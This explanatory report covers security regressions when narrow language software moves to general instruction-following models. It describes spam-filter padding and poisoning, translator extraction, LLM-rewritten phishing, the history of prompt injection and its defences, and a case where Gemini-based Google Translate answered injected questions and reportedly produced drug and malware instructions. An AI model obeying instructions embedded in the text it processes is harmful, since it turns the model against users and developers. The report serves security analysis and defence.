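# New attack surfaces created when narrow language software moves to general-purpose models

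## Fixed-function language software and its known weaknesses

Language software processes written text, for example by sorting mail, translating web pages or shortening articles. Until recently, nearly every such product ran on a fixed-function model, which its developers built or trained for one language task and which cannot take on another by request. Many products now run on an instruction-following model, a large language model trained to carry out tasks described in ordinary language. A migration replaces the fixed-function model in an existing product with an instruction-following one. Users may notice little, since interface elements such as the Translate button stay the same.

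Moving narrow language software to a general-purpose model can change its attack surface, the full set of points at which an attacker can influence a system or get something out of it. A security regression is a weakness that the new version of a product has and the old version did not. *Clouding the Mirror* (Koide, Nakano and Chiba, 2026) describes one in software that checks websites for phishing, the use of fraudulent pages and messages to trick people out of passwords or money. Large language models made this software vulnerable to prompt injection, in which a model follows text as an instruction when it should only have processed it as material. The paper also notes that older phishing detectors relied on predefined features and fixed reference sets, and often failed against unfamiliar kinds of attack.

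How much a weakness matters depends on the threat model, a written account of who might attack a system, by what means and for what purpose, and what the defenders assume to be safe. *Adversarial Robustness of Phishing Email Detection* (Ahmed and Pourmoafi, 2026) assumes an attacker who can reword an email before sending it but has no access to the classifier's weights, training data or confidence scores. A filter that withstands that attacker may still fail against one who can add messages to the training data.

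### What the older products could and could not do

Graham (2003), in *Better Bayesian Filtering*, traces Bayesian spam filtering to two papers given at the same conference in 1998. Sahami, Dumais and colleagues described an early filter in *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail*. They turned each message into a row of entries, most of which marked whether a given word was present. Other entries recorded stock phrases, the type of address the sender used, or whether the message had an attachment. The program kept the 500 most informative entries and returned one number, the probability that the message was junk. It blocked a message only if that probability was above 99.9%, because losing a real letter harms the user far more than seeing an advertisement. On 251 test messages, a version that used words alone caught 94.3% of the junk. With the phrases and other entries added, it caught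 98.3% and blocked no legitimate mail.

Such a filter cannot reply, summarize or explain. It ignores word order except in the phrases its designers listed. If a spammer writes a sentence asking the filter to let the message through, the filter weighs only the sentence's individual words as evidence.

A neural translator learns from sentences paired with their translations, often millions of pairs. One part of the network, the encoder, converts the source sentence into lists of numbers, and another, the decoder, produces the translation one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the decoder assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the source sentence and the tokens already produced. Training adjusts the network until the tokens of the reference translation get high probability. A question in French normally comes out as a question in English, and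 a command as a command, because the training pairs contain translations rather than responses.

Translation errors could still cause harm despite that narrowness. *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems* (Wallace, Stern and Song, 2020) mentions a person who was arrested after the Arabic for "good morning" in a Facebook post was mistranslated as "attack them", an error that occurred without anyone attacking the system.

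Older summarizers mostly selected sentences from the document. An extractive summarizer scores each sentence, for instance by how many of the document's frequent words it contains, how near the beginning it is, and how much it resembles the other sentences, then copies out the highest scorers. A compressing summarizer also deletes words or clauses from the sentences it keeps. Neither can add a telephone number or a warning that the document does not contain, or answer a question about the document. Their summaries can still mislead, because whoever writes the document can write a sentence that scores well, and deleting the wrong words can reverse a sentence's meaning. Later neural summarizers, trained on pairs of articles and summaries, composed their own wording and could include claims that were not in the source, but summarizing was still their only task.

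### The arithmetic of a spam filter

Sahami and colleagues used a method called naive Bayes. The naive part is an assumption that words occur independently of one another once the type of message is settled. This is false of real language, but it reduces the calculation to addition. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, write it as a sum of logarithms, which comes to this:

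log-odds of spam = ln [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + the sum, over the words, of ln [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)]

Here P(word | spam) is the share of spam messages that contain the word, and P(word | legitimate) is the share of legitimate messages that do. A word's weight is positive if the word is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate mail. The filter blocks a message whose total weight exceeds a threshold.

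*A Plan for Spam* (Graham, 2002) gives word probabilities from a real filter, which Graham built from about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones in his own mail. "Madam" and "promotion" each had a spam probability of .99, while "perl" and "python", both programming languages, each had .01. If spam and legitimate mail are equally common, the first term of the sum is zero and a probability p converts to a weight of ln [p / (1 − p)]. Graham blocked mail with a spam probability above .9, which corresponds to a total weight of 2.20. Leaving out neutral words, a short message would score as follows.

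| Words in the message | Weight of the last word | Total | Probability of spam | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| madam | +4.60 | 4.60 | 99% | blocked |
| madam, promotion | +4.60 | 9.19 | 99.99% | blocked |
| madam, promotion, perl | −4.60 | 4.60 | 99% | blocked |
| madam, promotion, perl, python | −4.60 | 0.00 | 50% | delivered |

The word "perl" lowers the total by 4.60 whether it appears in a program or in a sales pitch, because no word changes the weight of another. Graham capped word probabilities at .01 and .99, so a single word could never shift the total by more than 4.60. Defeating the filter takes several such words. One spam message did this by accident, reaching Graham's inbox because it was full of words from his normal correspondence, including "perl" and "python".

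Retraining changes the weights. Suppose a word appears in 10% of legitimate messages and 0.1% of spam, which gives it a weight of ln (0.001 / 0.1), or −4.6. Spammers start adding the word until it appears in 10% of spam as well. After the next round of training, its weight is ln 1, or zero. If the same happens to both "perl" and "python", the score of the four-word message in the table returns to 9.19 and the filter blocks it again. If spammers push the word into 30% of spam, its weight rises to +1.1, and it then counts as evidence of spam in any message that contains it, including legitimate ones.

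### Padding spam with harmless words

Graham thought deliberate padding would be hard because each user's filter would learn from that user's own mail, whose vocabulary a spammer could not know. That defence weakens when one filter serves everybody. In 2005 Lowd and Meek tested shared filters trained on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. They set the filters to wrongly block 10% of legitimate messages (the false positive rate), then counted how many added words it took to get half of the blocked spam through.

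Adding random dictionary words to a spam message made the filter more likely to catch it, because so much spam already contained them. Adding the most frequent words of everyday English worked, but only at around 850 words or more per message. Better-chosen lists, made without any access to the filter, needed 112 words against naive Bayes and 149 against a maximum entropy filter, which also adds up word weights but learns them by directly fitting the boundary between spam and legitimate mail. An attacker who could send test messages and see the results needed only 29 words against naive Bayes and 9 against maximum entropy, but had to send more than 60,000 test messages.

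The maximum entropy filter was the more accurate of the two on ordinary mail, missing 31% less spam, but an attacker who could probe it needed fewer words to defeat it. It had learned very large weights for some words, which are the words an attacker looks for. High accuracy on untouched mail was a poor guide to resistance, and tests of phishing classifiers twenty years later found the same.

Retraining worked well in this study. The best-informed attack had cut the amount of spam blocked by 87% for naive Bayes and by over 99% for maximum entropy. After the researchers added padded messages to the training data, both filters performed within about 1.5% of their original level. The researchers called the experiment preliminary, and it covers only the case where the filter's owner obtains labelled examples of the attack before the spammer switches to a new list of words.

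### Poisoning the training data

Retraining also exposes a filter to attack, because attackers write some of the mail it learns from. They can use that mail to corrupt the filter itself rather than to disguise a spam message. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) reviewed early tests of this idea, including one in which a poisoned filter became more likely to classify messages as spam and so blocked more legitimate mail.

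Nelson, Barreno and colleagues gave the fullest demonstration in 2008, when they attacked SpamBayes, a free spam filter with over 700,000 downloads. They assumed that an attacker could get messages into the training set, correctly labelled as spam. Their messages contained very large numbers of ordinary words. SpamBayes learned to associate those words with spam, which made it more likely to classify legitimate mail containing them as spam too. With 101 such messages in a training set of about 10,000, accuracy fell so far that most users would have gained nothing from keeping the filter on.

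The 1% figure is less alarming than it sounds because the attack messages were enormous. At 2% of the messages, the attack mail contained more than six times as many words as all the other mail, so an administrator who checked message size would have had a good chance of spotting it. A narrower version of the attack is more worrying. The attacker wants to keep the recipient from seeing one particular email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract, and guesses some of the words it will contain. With 300 attack messages aimed at a mailbox of 5,000, guessing 30% of the words was enough to change the label on 60% of the targeted emails.

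Nelson and colleagues also tried a defence that measures how much each new message harms the filter's accuracy and excludes the harmful ones from training. In a small trial, it caught every message of the broad attack and rejected no ordinary spam. It could not identify the targeted attack's messages, because their damage shows only when the targeted email arrives.

### Small edits and copied models

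Neural classifiers that take context into account eventually joined word-counting filters, and researchers expected them to be harder to fool. Their characteristic weakness is the adversarial example, an input with small changes that preserve its meaning for a person but alter the model's output. Ahmed and Pourmoafi tested whether neural classifiers are harder to fool by training a word-weighting classifier and DistilBERT, a compact neural language model tuned for this single task, on the same 82,255 emails. The word-weighting classifier scored 98.6% on ordinary test emails and DistilBERT scored 99.0%, but both scored about 64% on 275 emails with altered words and characters.

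Most of the fall came from legitimate emails. The test set included 112 of them, altered in the same way, and the two classifiers flagged 78 and 85 as phishing. Phishers have little reason to alter other people's legitimate emails, so the share of phishing missed is a better measure of evasion. It rose from a little over 1% to 13% for the word-weighting classifier and 9% for DistilBERT. This is a real weakness, but much smaller than the headline number makes it appear. The study used one small test set and a single training run, which is too little evidence to rank the two designs.

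Machine translators have the same fault. Wallace and colleagues found in 2020 that changing 100°F to 102°F in an English cry for help led Google's translator to give the temperature in German as 22°C, which is mild. They also found phrases that, when added to almost any text, made Bing's translator drop whatever followed. Finding such inputs efficiently requires the model's internal gradients, which show how each change to the input would affect the output. Companies keep the gradients of their commercial translators private, so Wallace and colleagues first built copies of the translators and used those to find the inputs.

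An attacker can copy a translation model through its public interface by submitting many sentences, collecting the translations and training a new model on the resulting pairs. Lowd and Meek's *Adversarial Learning* provided an early theoretical basis for this sort of reverse engineering, with efficient algorithms for recovering enough about a linear classifier to attack it. For English to German, Wallace and colleagues queried the Google, Bing and Systran translators with some 4.5 million sentences. They scored the copies with BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how far a translation's wording overlaps with a human reference. Bing's translator scored 32.9 and its copy 32.4, and no copy fell more than 0.6 below its original on the standard news test. They estimated that the query data cost as little as $10.

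An attacker could copy a fixed-function translator, taking its commercial value, and then use the copy to find errors that carried over to the original. One defence returned slightly different translations, chosen to mislead the copy's training. This reduced both problems but made the service slower and its translations worse for everyone else. Even when the translator's output was wrong, offensive or incomplete, it was still an attempt at translation, so the attacker gained no new function.

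### Phishing that a machine has rewritten

Language models have made evasion easier even where the defender has not migrated, because the attacker can use one anyway. Padding adds words with negative weights to offset the positive weights of suspicious words. If a language model rewrites the message without words such as "madam" and "promotion", their positive weights are gone and padding is unnecessary. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) compared word and context similarity and found that machine-written phishing was closer to legitimate mail than older phishing was.

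*Next-Generation Phishing* (Afane, Wei and colleagues, 2024) tested several filters, including working products, on phishing emails rephrased by a language model. The test used 1,200 messages, half of them legitimate. Under the more effective of two rewriting methods, accuracy fell from 96.8% to 88.0% for Gmail, from 95.8% to 86.5% for the widely used open-source filter SpamAssassin, and from 93.8% to 81.4% for a naive Bayes classifier. A research poster by Liu and Stirewalt, *Evaluating Adversarial LLM Rewriting Attacks Against NLP-Based Phishing Detectors*, reports a similar loss. Rewriting lowered detection from 99.7% to 88.0%, while adding harmless words to the start of the message lowered it only to 95.9%.

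*SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested ten phishing detectors, including SpamAssassin, on collections of human-written and machine-written mail. Nine did worse on the machine-written mail. SecureNet, a research detector that did best on human-written phishing, fell from 0.78 to 0.53 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is guesswork. The collections differed in other ways too, so authorship may not account for the whole gap. A more controlled test started from the same 1,600 phishing messages and varied only the rewriting procedure, and the detectors' results still changed significantly. The choice of language model also mattered. On phishing written by a DeepSeek model, SecureNet caught 7.4% and a simpler classifier caught 87.8%, so it is hard to treat machine-written phishing as a single category that filters either catch or miss.

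Retraining still helps simple classifiers detect rephrased phishing. When Afane and colleagues added machine-rephrased emails to the training data of three such classifiers, average accuracy on rephrased phishing rose by between 10% and 13%, and the best reached 94.4%. All five large language models they tested as detectors also lost accuracy on rephrased mail, so vulnerability to rewriting carries over when a filter migrates to a language model and does not count as a regression.

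## What changes when a general model takes over the task

Suppose an office receives an email from an unknown sender offering cheap chairs. Near the end, the sender asks any software processing the email to treat it as legitimate. An older filter that weighs words would only add the words in that request to its total.

After a migration, the application puts the email after an instruction that the developer has written in plain English, such as a request to say whether the email below is spam and give a one-sentence reason. Markers usually show where each part begins. The combined text is the prompt. A tokenizer cuts the prompt into tokens and replaces each with its number in the vocabulary. The model turns each number into a vector (a list of numbers), passes the vectors through its layers and produces its answer one token at a time, as the decoder of a neural translator does.

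| | Word-weighting filter | Instruction-following model |
|---|---|---|
| What sets the task | The program's code and the weights it learned from labelled mail | A written instruction in the same prompt as the email |
| What it takes from the email | Which known words appear | The whole text, in order |
| Effect of a sentence addressed to the software | Each word adds its usual weight | The sentence may change what the model does |
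| Output | A score | Text on any subject |
| How the owner corrects a mistake | Retrains on new mail | Rewrites the instruction or changes the model |

### Why nothing reliably marks the command

A conventional model gives the word "email" the same number and the same starting vector whether the developer or the sender typed it. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) points out that the model therefore has to learn in training to infer from context whether a token belongs to an instruction or to the material it is processing.

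The two parts then mix. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, write out the step where this happens, which is called attention. At each position in the sequence, the model computes a weighted sum of information from the tokens so far, and that sum splits into two:

result = sum over the developer's tokens of (weight × value) + sum over the sender's tokens of (weight × value)

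The value is the information a token passes on, and the model calculates the weights from the text itself. The sender's words have to take part in the calculation that produces the verdict, because if a developer set the sender's half to zero, the model would have no information about the email and could not classify it.

A model has to understand what sentences mean to classify email well. For the message about chairs, it has to recognize that one sentence is a request, what the request is for, and that it is aimed at software. A good summary would also mention the request. A model that understands this much has most of what it needs to carry out the request, and only training keeps it from doing so. But developers also train these models to follow instructions in text. The model cannot treat every command in an email as an attack either, because legitimate emails often contain commands,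 such as to reply by Friday or open the attached invoice.

Suppliers add markers that label text as coming from the developer, the user or an outside document. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested whether a model's internal state reflects those labels. The researchers wrapped identical passages of web text in each of five role markers, then trained simple classifiers to identify the role from the model's internal state. Since the passages were the same, the classifiers could learn only the effect of the markers. In a conversation about gardening, the classifiers gave text that the model had written as its own reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning. The figure was 83% without any markers and 85% when markers labelled the whole conversation as the user's words, so the wording affected the result far more than the markers did.

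The gardening test was a single conversation with one model, but the same measurement predicted the outcome of attacks. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent (a model that can act through software tools) send out private data, the success rate rose from 2% where role confusion in the model's internal state was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

### How the weakness became public

Preamble, an AI safety start-up, found that GPT-3 was vulnerable to prompt injection while using the OpenAI model for classification, the same sort of job that a spam filter does. According to its paper *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), Preamble reported the problem to OpenAI on May 3, 2022. It kept the report private until September 22. Selvi (2022), in *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks*, names Jon Cefalu as the person who made the report.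 On May 13, a Twitter user called @himbodhisattva asked whether services built on GPT-3 could suffer a "prompt-injection attack", and Willison (2025) credits that post with coining the term.

Few people noticed the attack until September 11, 2022, when Riley Goodside posted examples that used a translation prompt. GPT-3 was told to translate a text from English to French, but the text contained its own instruction, and the model followed that one, printing a phrase the text's writer had chosen. A longer prompt, which warned the model that the text might contain tricks, failed in the same way. The next day, the software developer Simon Willison named the attack "prompt injection", and the name lasted. *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) also showed that an attacker could make a model with a translation prompt output the developer's own instruction.

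A public case followed within days. Remoteli.io, a remote job site, ran a Twitter bot on GPT-3 that replied to posts about remote work. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, users got the bot to repeat embarrassing phrases, hundreds of others joined in, and the bot shut down. On September 16, Willison (2022) wrote in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection, an older attack on databases, but had no reliable answer to prompt injection.

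In all these cases the attacker typed directly into the product. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) described indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker puts an instruction in a web page or document and waits for someone else's software to read it. The attacker needs no account with the product, and the victim is its user. Software that processes email is normally exposed to this attack, since strangers write much of the mail.

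The discovery predates the Inverse Scaling Prize, which a competing account credits with it. The prize was a contest for tasks on which language models do worse as they get larger. *Inverse Scaling Prize second round winners* gives the opening date as June 27, 2022, nearly eight weeks after Preamble's report and six weeks after the tweet. The contest did contribute a measurement. Derik Kauffman, Aaron Kirtland, Andrew Gritsevskiy and Joe Cavanagh entered a task in which a model had to repeat or capitalize a sentence containing a command without following the command. Small models copied the sentence, while large ones carried out the command. Across the full range of sizes, errors first fell and then rose.

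That result fits the idea that a model has to understand a command before it can obey it, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Some of the effect may have come from a mismatch in format, because a reader found that one of OpenAI's models answered correctly when the sentence began with a lower-case letter, like the worked examples in the prompt. The models also date from 2022, and size alone is a poor guide to how today's models behave.

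### The NCSC's argument against the SQL comparison

Programs use SQL to query databases. In an SQL injection, a website builds a query by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, and the visitor types something that the database reads as part of the command. Programmers fixed this with parameterized queries, which have a blank where the visitor's text will go. The database settles the query's structure before filling the blank, so the text can't become a command, however it is worded.

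In 2022, Willison hoped for a model with one input for the instruction and another for the text. OpenAI already had an editing model with separate inputs, but it was still vulnerable to prompt injection. In an April 2023 update, Willison judged this solution extremely difficult, if not impossible, given how language models were designed at the time.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warns that comparing the two attacks is dangerous because it leads experienced engineers to expect an equivalent fix. A database engine handles commands and stored values differently, so programmers can enforce the boundary between them. A language model only predicts the next token and has no such boundary. Marking the data, training the model to prioritize the developer's instructions and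 scanning for attacks are all attempts to add one. The post concludes that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be.

David C proposes treating the model as a confused deputy, a program that has legitimate powers and is tricked into using them for someone who lacks them. For example, a print service that can open every file on a server and prints any file a user names would print the payroll for someone who isn't allowed to read it. The fix is to check the permissions of the person asking. An email assistant that can forward messages has the same problem when it acts on a stranger's email, but the fix is harder because the model processes the stranger's words and the owner's together. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" for this reason.

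If a developer assumes that someone will eventually trick the model, the main concern is what the model can do when that happens. An attacker can do more with an assistant that can send mail than with a spam filter that can only move a message to a folder. The NCSC post endorses a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. If a product cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model.

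### Could training or a new architecture separate them?

In *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, a 2024 essay, Schneier thinks researchers will eventually find a way to separate instructions from data in language models. He compares the models to the American telephone network of the 1960s, which carried its control tones on the same line as callers' voices. People who could reproduce the tones made free calls. AT&T could change the tones or keep them secret, but the fraud stopped only when a new system in the 1980s moved the control signals to a separate channel. Such a separation is harder for language models because their usefulness depends on letting text alter their behaviour.

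Zverev and colleagues have built a partial version, ASIDE, which gives every token two vectors, one for instructions and a rotated copy for data. The application chooses between them based on where the text came from, so nothing a sender types can change which one is used. This suits an email program, where message content should always count as data. The researchers trained six models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, with and without the rotation, and tested them on standard sets of indirect injections. An attack counted as successful if the output violated the developer's instruction in the way each test specified.

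| Benchmark | Ordinary model | With ASIDE |
|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text tasks | 14.7% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, code tasks | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| StruQ, attacks of familiar types | 45.6% | 28.1% |
| StruQ, attacks of unfamiliar types | 45% | 36% |

These are real reductions, and the models did about as well as before on ordinary tasks. They show that engineers can build in the distinction between instructions and data that current designs lack. But the ASIDE version of Llama 3.1 8B still followed some of the injections, even though a simple classifier could tell its instruction tokens from its data tokens with 100% accuracy from the first layer. The model therefore needs both a reliable label and the ability to act on it every time, which it still learns from examples. ASIDE's tests used small models without safety training and a single exchange, so they don't show how well the method would work in a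 leading commercial model.

Pant and colleagues argue that no amount of training can close the gap completely. Part of their proof concerns the best possible guess at whether a given vector came from the developer or from an outsider. If each source is equally common, the lowest achievable error is

error = ½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if vectors from the two sources are distributed identically and 1 if they never overlap. At a TV of 0.98, even a perfect classifier would be wrong 1% of the time. The rest of the argument is that training covers finitely many examples, while an attacker can express the same content in endlessly many forms, so training cannot guarantee that the model will treat them all alike.

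The proof is narrower than its title suggests. The starting vectors for developers' and outsiders' text certainly overlap, because both groups use words such as "the". Deeper in the network, where context has been mixed into the vectors, the paper assumes overlap without proving it. The proof also shows that no guarantee is possible, but it does not estimate how often a model would fail. It does not apply to designs that process the two kinds of text in separate networks, block attention between them, or leave decisions about tools to an outside program.

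Even a low failure rate matters more in security than elsewhere, because an attacker can keep trying. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) notes that when a separation holds only with some probability, attackers can use automated search to find the exceptions. If 50 different attempts each had an independent 4.9% chance of success, the figure in the table, at least one would succeed 92% of the time.

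A good model can now withstand a great deal of casual attack, which was not true in 2022, but nobody has shown a model that withstands all of it. Willison (2026) describes a challenge in which people sent 6,000 emails to an assistant running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, trying to make it reveal a secret. None succeeded, but the assistant had also been given written rules against following instructions in email, and the challenge covered only one set-up and one kind of goal. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes a larger contest in which 464 people made over 272,000 attempts on 13 leading models. Every model failed at least some of the time.

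This evidence casts more doubt on the NCSC's word "inherently" than on its practical advice. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) uses the SQL comparison to reach a similar position. Parameterized queries work because SQL has a fixed grammar that separates a command from a value. Natural language has no such grammar, so the paper argues that the separation has to be enforced outside the model.

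Separating instructions from data is easiest in narrow products. A translator never has a reason to follow an instruction in the text it translates, whereas the owner of a general assistant may well ask it to do what an email says. Even perfect separation would not be enough. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that false data can mislead a system that follows no outside instructions. If a fraudster sends an invoice with the wrong bank account number, a model that copies the number into a payment form helps the fraudster, even though the invoice contains no command.

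### Abilities and inputs the old product lacked

Older translation software could only attempt translations, so an attacker could not make it do a different task. An instruction-following model keeps its other abilities even when a developer tells it only to translate. *SoK: PIAtlas* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) lists examples of what an injection can make a narrow product do, including getting a translation tool to write computer code and a support bot to recommend a competitor. Safety training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests may not prevent these outputs, because they need not be harmful in themselves. The developer's prompt is also a new target for theft, since older software such as a word-weighting filter has no written instructions to reveal.

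The range of possible input grows too. Damianakis and Psounis calculate that there are about 10^250 different sequences of 50 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, far too many to test. A filter with 500 yes-or-no entries also has too many possible inputs to test, about 10^150, but each entry has a fixed weight that the owner can look up. In an instruction-following model, the effect of a sentence depends on everything around it. Such a model may also accept several languages, long attachments and images, each of which gives an attacker another way to express the same request. For this reason, David C warns against defences that block known bad phrases.

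Longer input and output also cost more. The challenge with 6,000 emails used $500 in tokens, or about 8 cents per email, while adding up word weights costs almost nothing. An attacker can try to run up a company's bill or slow its service without obtaining any information. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) includes this risk, called unbounded consumption, in its comparison of language-model risks with older web attacks.

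### How much an answer can carry

Free text also gives stolen information a way out. The most information an answer can carry, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible answers. A verdict of "spam" or "not spam" has two, so it carries at most 1 bit. A text of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has 50,000^100 possibilities:

100 × log₂ 50,000 ≈ 100 × 15.61 ≈ 1,560 bits

| Answer | Most it can carry |
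|---|---|
| Spam or not spam | 1 bit |
| One of ten folders | 3.3 bits |
| 10 tokens of free text | 156 bits |
| 100 tokens of free text | about 1,560 bits |

Readable English carries much less than this maximum, because most sequences of tokens are gibberish, but one short reply can still easily hold a six-digit login code (about 20 bits) or a 16-digit card number (about 53 bits). If the model can give only a spam verdict, an attacker would need to see at least 20 verdicts to recover the login code. This limit is the main reason to use constrained output, in which the model may answer only from a fixed list or in a fixed format.

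The calculation only bounds how much information can leak, not the harm a wrong answer can do. A single wrong bit is enough to deliver a phishing email or reject a job applicant. The calculation also doesn't account for what other software does with the answer. If a web page runs the model's output as code, even a short answer can do a great deal of damage. Singh and colleagues treat this as a separate risk, improper output handling.

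### When the supplier changes the model

The owner of an older filter usually controlled when it changed. If spammers found a weakness, the owner could retrain the filter, as Lowd and Meek did with good results. A company that rents a model through a supplier's interface usually has less control. The supplier may replace or retire the model, and the same prompt can then produce different answers even if the company hasn't changed its own code.

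An update can improve security, and the progress since 2022 suggests that many have. It can also reopen a weakness the company thought it had fixed. Damianakis and Psounis note that a model's vulnerabilities depend more on its family and training than on its capability, so a new version that scores higher on ordinary tasks may not resist the same attacks. A company that tested its spam filter with one version has to repeat the tests with the next, which it can do in time only if the supplier announces the change or lets customers stay on a fixed version.

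## Translation

In December 2025, Google moved part of Google Translate to its Gemini language models and kept the older translation model available. Within two months, users found that the new version sometimes answered a question instead of translating it, which the old version did not do. Having both models in one product makes the effect of the migration easier to see than in most cases.

Once the user has chosen the languages, a fixed-function translator works out the translation Y from the source text X:

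Y = f(X)

*Bridging the Linguistic Divide* (2025), a survey of translation with large language models, writes the newer method as

Y = f(prompt, X)

In this section, "prompt" means only the instruction to translate, without the source text. According to the survey, translations improve if the prompt also names the subject of the text or lists about ten relevant keywords. But with a general-purpose model, the source text can contain something that resembles a prompt, and the model has no reliable way to distinguish it from the actual prompt.

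### Google Translate starts answering questions

Google began using Gemini in Translate with a small trial. Engadget's *Google Translate now offers Gemini-assisted translations* describes a menu that let some iPhone users choose between a "Fast" mode and an "Advanced" mode, which used Gemini. Advanced covered only English paired with French or Spanish. On December 12, 2025, Yao (2025) announced a wider launch in *Bringing state-of-the-art Gemini translation capabilities to Google Translate*, with Gemini-based translation between English and nearly 20 other languages, starting in the United States and India. Yao, a Google vice-president, said it would better handle idioms such as "stealing my thunder", which make no sense when translated word for word.

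By early February 2026, a Tumblr user called Argumate had posted screenshots of Google Translate answering questions. Argumate had entered each question in Chinese, with a request in English to answer it. *Prompt injection in Google Translate reveals base model behaviors behind task-specific fine-tuning* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports an attempt to repeat this on February 7, using a desktop browser and a connection routed through Chicago. All of Argumate's tests worked except one asking for an opinion of Google's founders, which Google Translate refused to give.

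The tester got the software to answer a sum correctly, name the capital of France, and plainly describe the 1989 killings in Beijing. The attack worked about half the time when the tester asked whether the software thought it was conscious. The post does not give the number of attempts behind that figure.

The attack worked when translating Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Arabic and French text into English, but failed when translating from English into other languages. The system translated requests written in French, German or Japanese as ordinary text, and did the same with reworded versions of the English request. The tester could not explain why the wording mattered so much, but suggested that the phrase might happen to resemble the instructions Google had used in training. One person found these limits in a single day of trials, and other wordings soon circulated on Reddit.

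Several people could not reproduce the behaviour at all, and others could do so only under some settings. One person who replied to the post failed on February 10 both with automatic language detection and with the language set by hand, while another succeeded only with automatic detection. A third got an answer in desktop Firefox, but an ordinary translation when the same browser identified itself as a phone. In *Google Translate PWNED*, Haines describes a security trainer's attempt from an account without the Advanced option. The service translated the Japanese text into English but did not act on the added request.

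Most of these failures do not count against the original finding, because Google was serving different models to different people, and someone without access to Gemini should get a plain translation. Android Authority's *People are getting Google Translate to chat instead of translate* (2026) reported on February 9 that only Advanced mode was affected and that users could avoid the problem by switching to Classic, the older model. Android Central's *Google Translate’s latest upgrade surprised everyone by turning into a chatbot* said the same and added that the problem occurred mostly with languages such as Chinese and Japanese.

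Nobody has published a systematic comparison of the two modes, so the evidence favoring Classic comes from scattered trials and from what is known about how such models work. This is still good evidence of a security regression, but it does not show that Classic is safe in general, since Classic may still have the faults that Wallace and colleagues found in older translators.

### Dangerous content and Google's response

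The Decoder's *The new Gemini-based Google Translate can be hacked with simple words* reports that a person known as Pliny the Liberator, who specializes in getting around the safety rules of language models, made Google Translate produce instructions for making drugs and malware. The evidence is screenshots posted on X, and the report does not say whether the instructions would have worked. But Haines points out that Gemini's safety measures are supposed to block such material. If the screenshots are genuine, the translation product gave access to a general model with weaker protection than Google's own chatbot.

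Google had not commented publicly when Android Authority and Android Central published their stories, and it does not appear to have announced a fix since. It is unclear whether the attack still works, because Google can change the model behind the service without telling anyone, and people were already getting inconsistent results three days after the first replication.

Google's bug bounty rules may have affected how the flaw became public. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* reports that the company excluded prompt injection from the program, while saying that it cared deeply about the issue. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that Google still encouraged researchers to report such problems. The LessWrong tester considered filing a report, noted the exclusion and published instead. Argumate's screenshots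 were already public, so a private report would have kept little secret.

### What the answers show about the model

The answers are strong evidence that the model behind Advanced mode could do more than translate, because a translation of a question about the capital of France would not contain the word "Paris" unless the question did. This ability is unsurprising, since Google had said that the feature was built with Gemini.

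We can only guess which Gemini model it was and what Google had done to it. When users asked the software what it was, the answer was a large language model trained by Google, and in other tests the answer was Gemini 1.5 Pro. The Decoder rightly treats that name as unreliable, since a language model can produce a plausible name without information about its own version. Commenters on the LessWrong post tried to identify the model from the year it gave as the current one. One settled on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, while others suspected a smaller Google model designed to be cheap to run.

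Other answers show how unreliable the model's descriptions of itself are, and they look like sample answers from a phrasebook. They included claims that it was a teacher, had a family and enjoyed watching films. When asked about its hair, it returned a sentence with a blank for the colour. One answer stated that it could not speak French, but in another test it correctly explained a French word.

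The same applies to its claim to be conscious. The post suggested that the model claims consciousness by default and that chatbots deny it only because developers train them to. A reader replied that the model was probably making up examples of how somebody might answer, which explains the hair and the teaching job much better.

The post's title also assumes that Google fine-tuned the model for translation, meaning that it trained an existing model further on that task. Google has not said whether it did this or instructed a general model to translate. The difference matters because fine-tuned translators were harder to divert in tests from 2024.

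### Who could be harmed

In the reported cases, the person who typed the text also wrote the request to answer it, so the attack is direct, although the LessWrong post calls it indirect. The user gets a free but rather poor chatbot, and Google pays for the computing and is embarrassed. Apart from the dangerous content, the harm is small. Android Central saw no real harm in the problem.

The risk would be greater if the text came from somebody else. People often translate letters, messages and web pages because they cannot read the original, so they would have no easy way to notice if the writer had manipulated the translation. An older translation program can also get a date or a sum of money wrong, but an attacker has to search for an input that causes the right mistake, as Wallace and colleagues did with their copied models. An attacker who can state the desired result in plain English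 needs much less skill.

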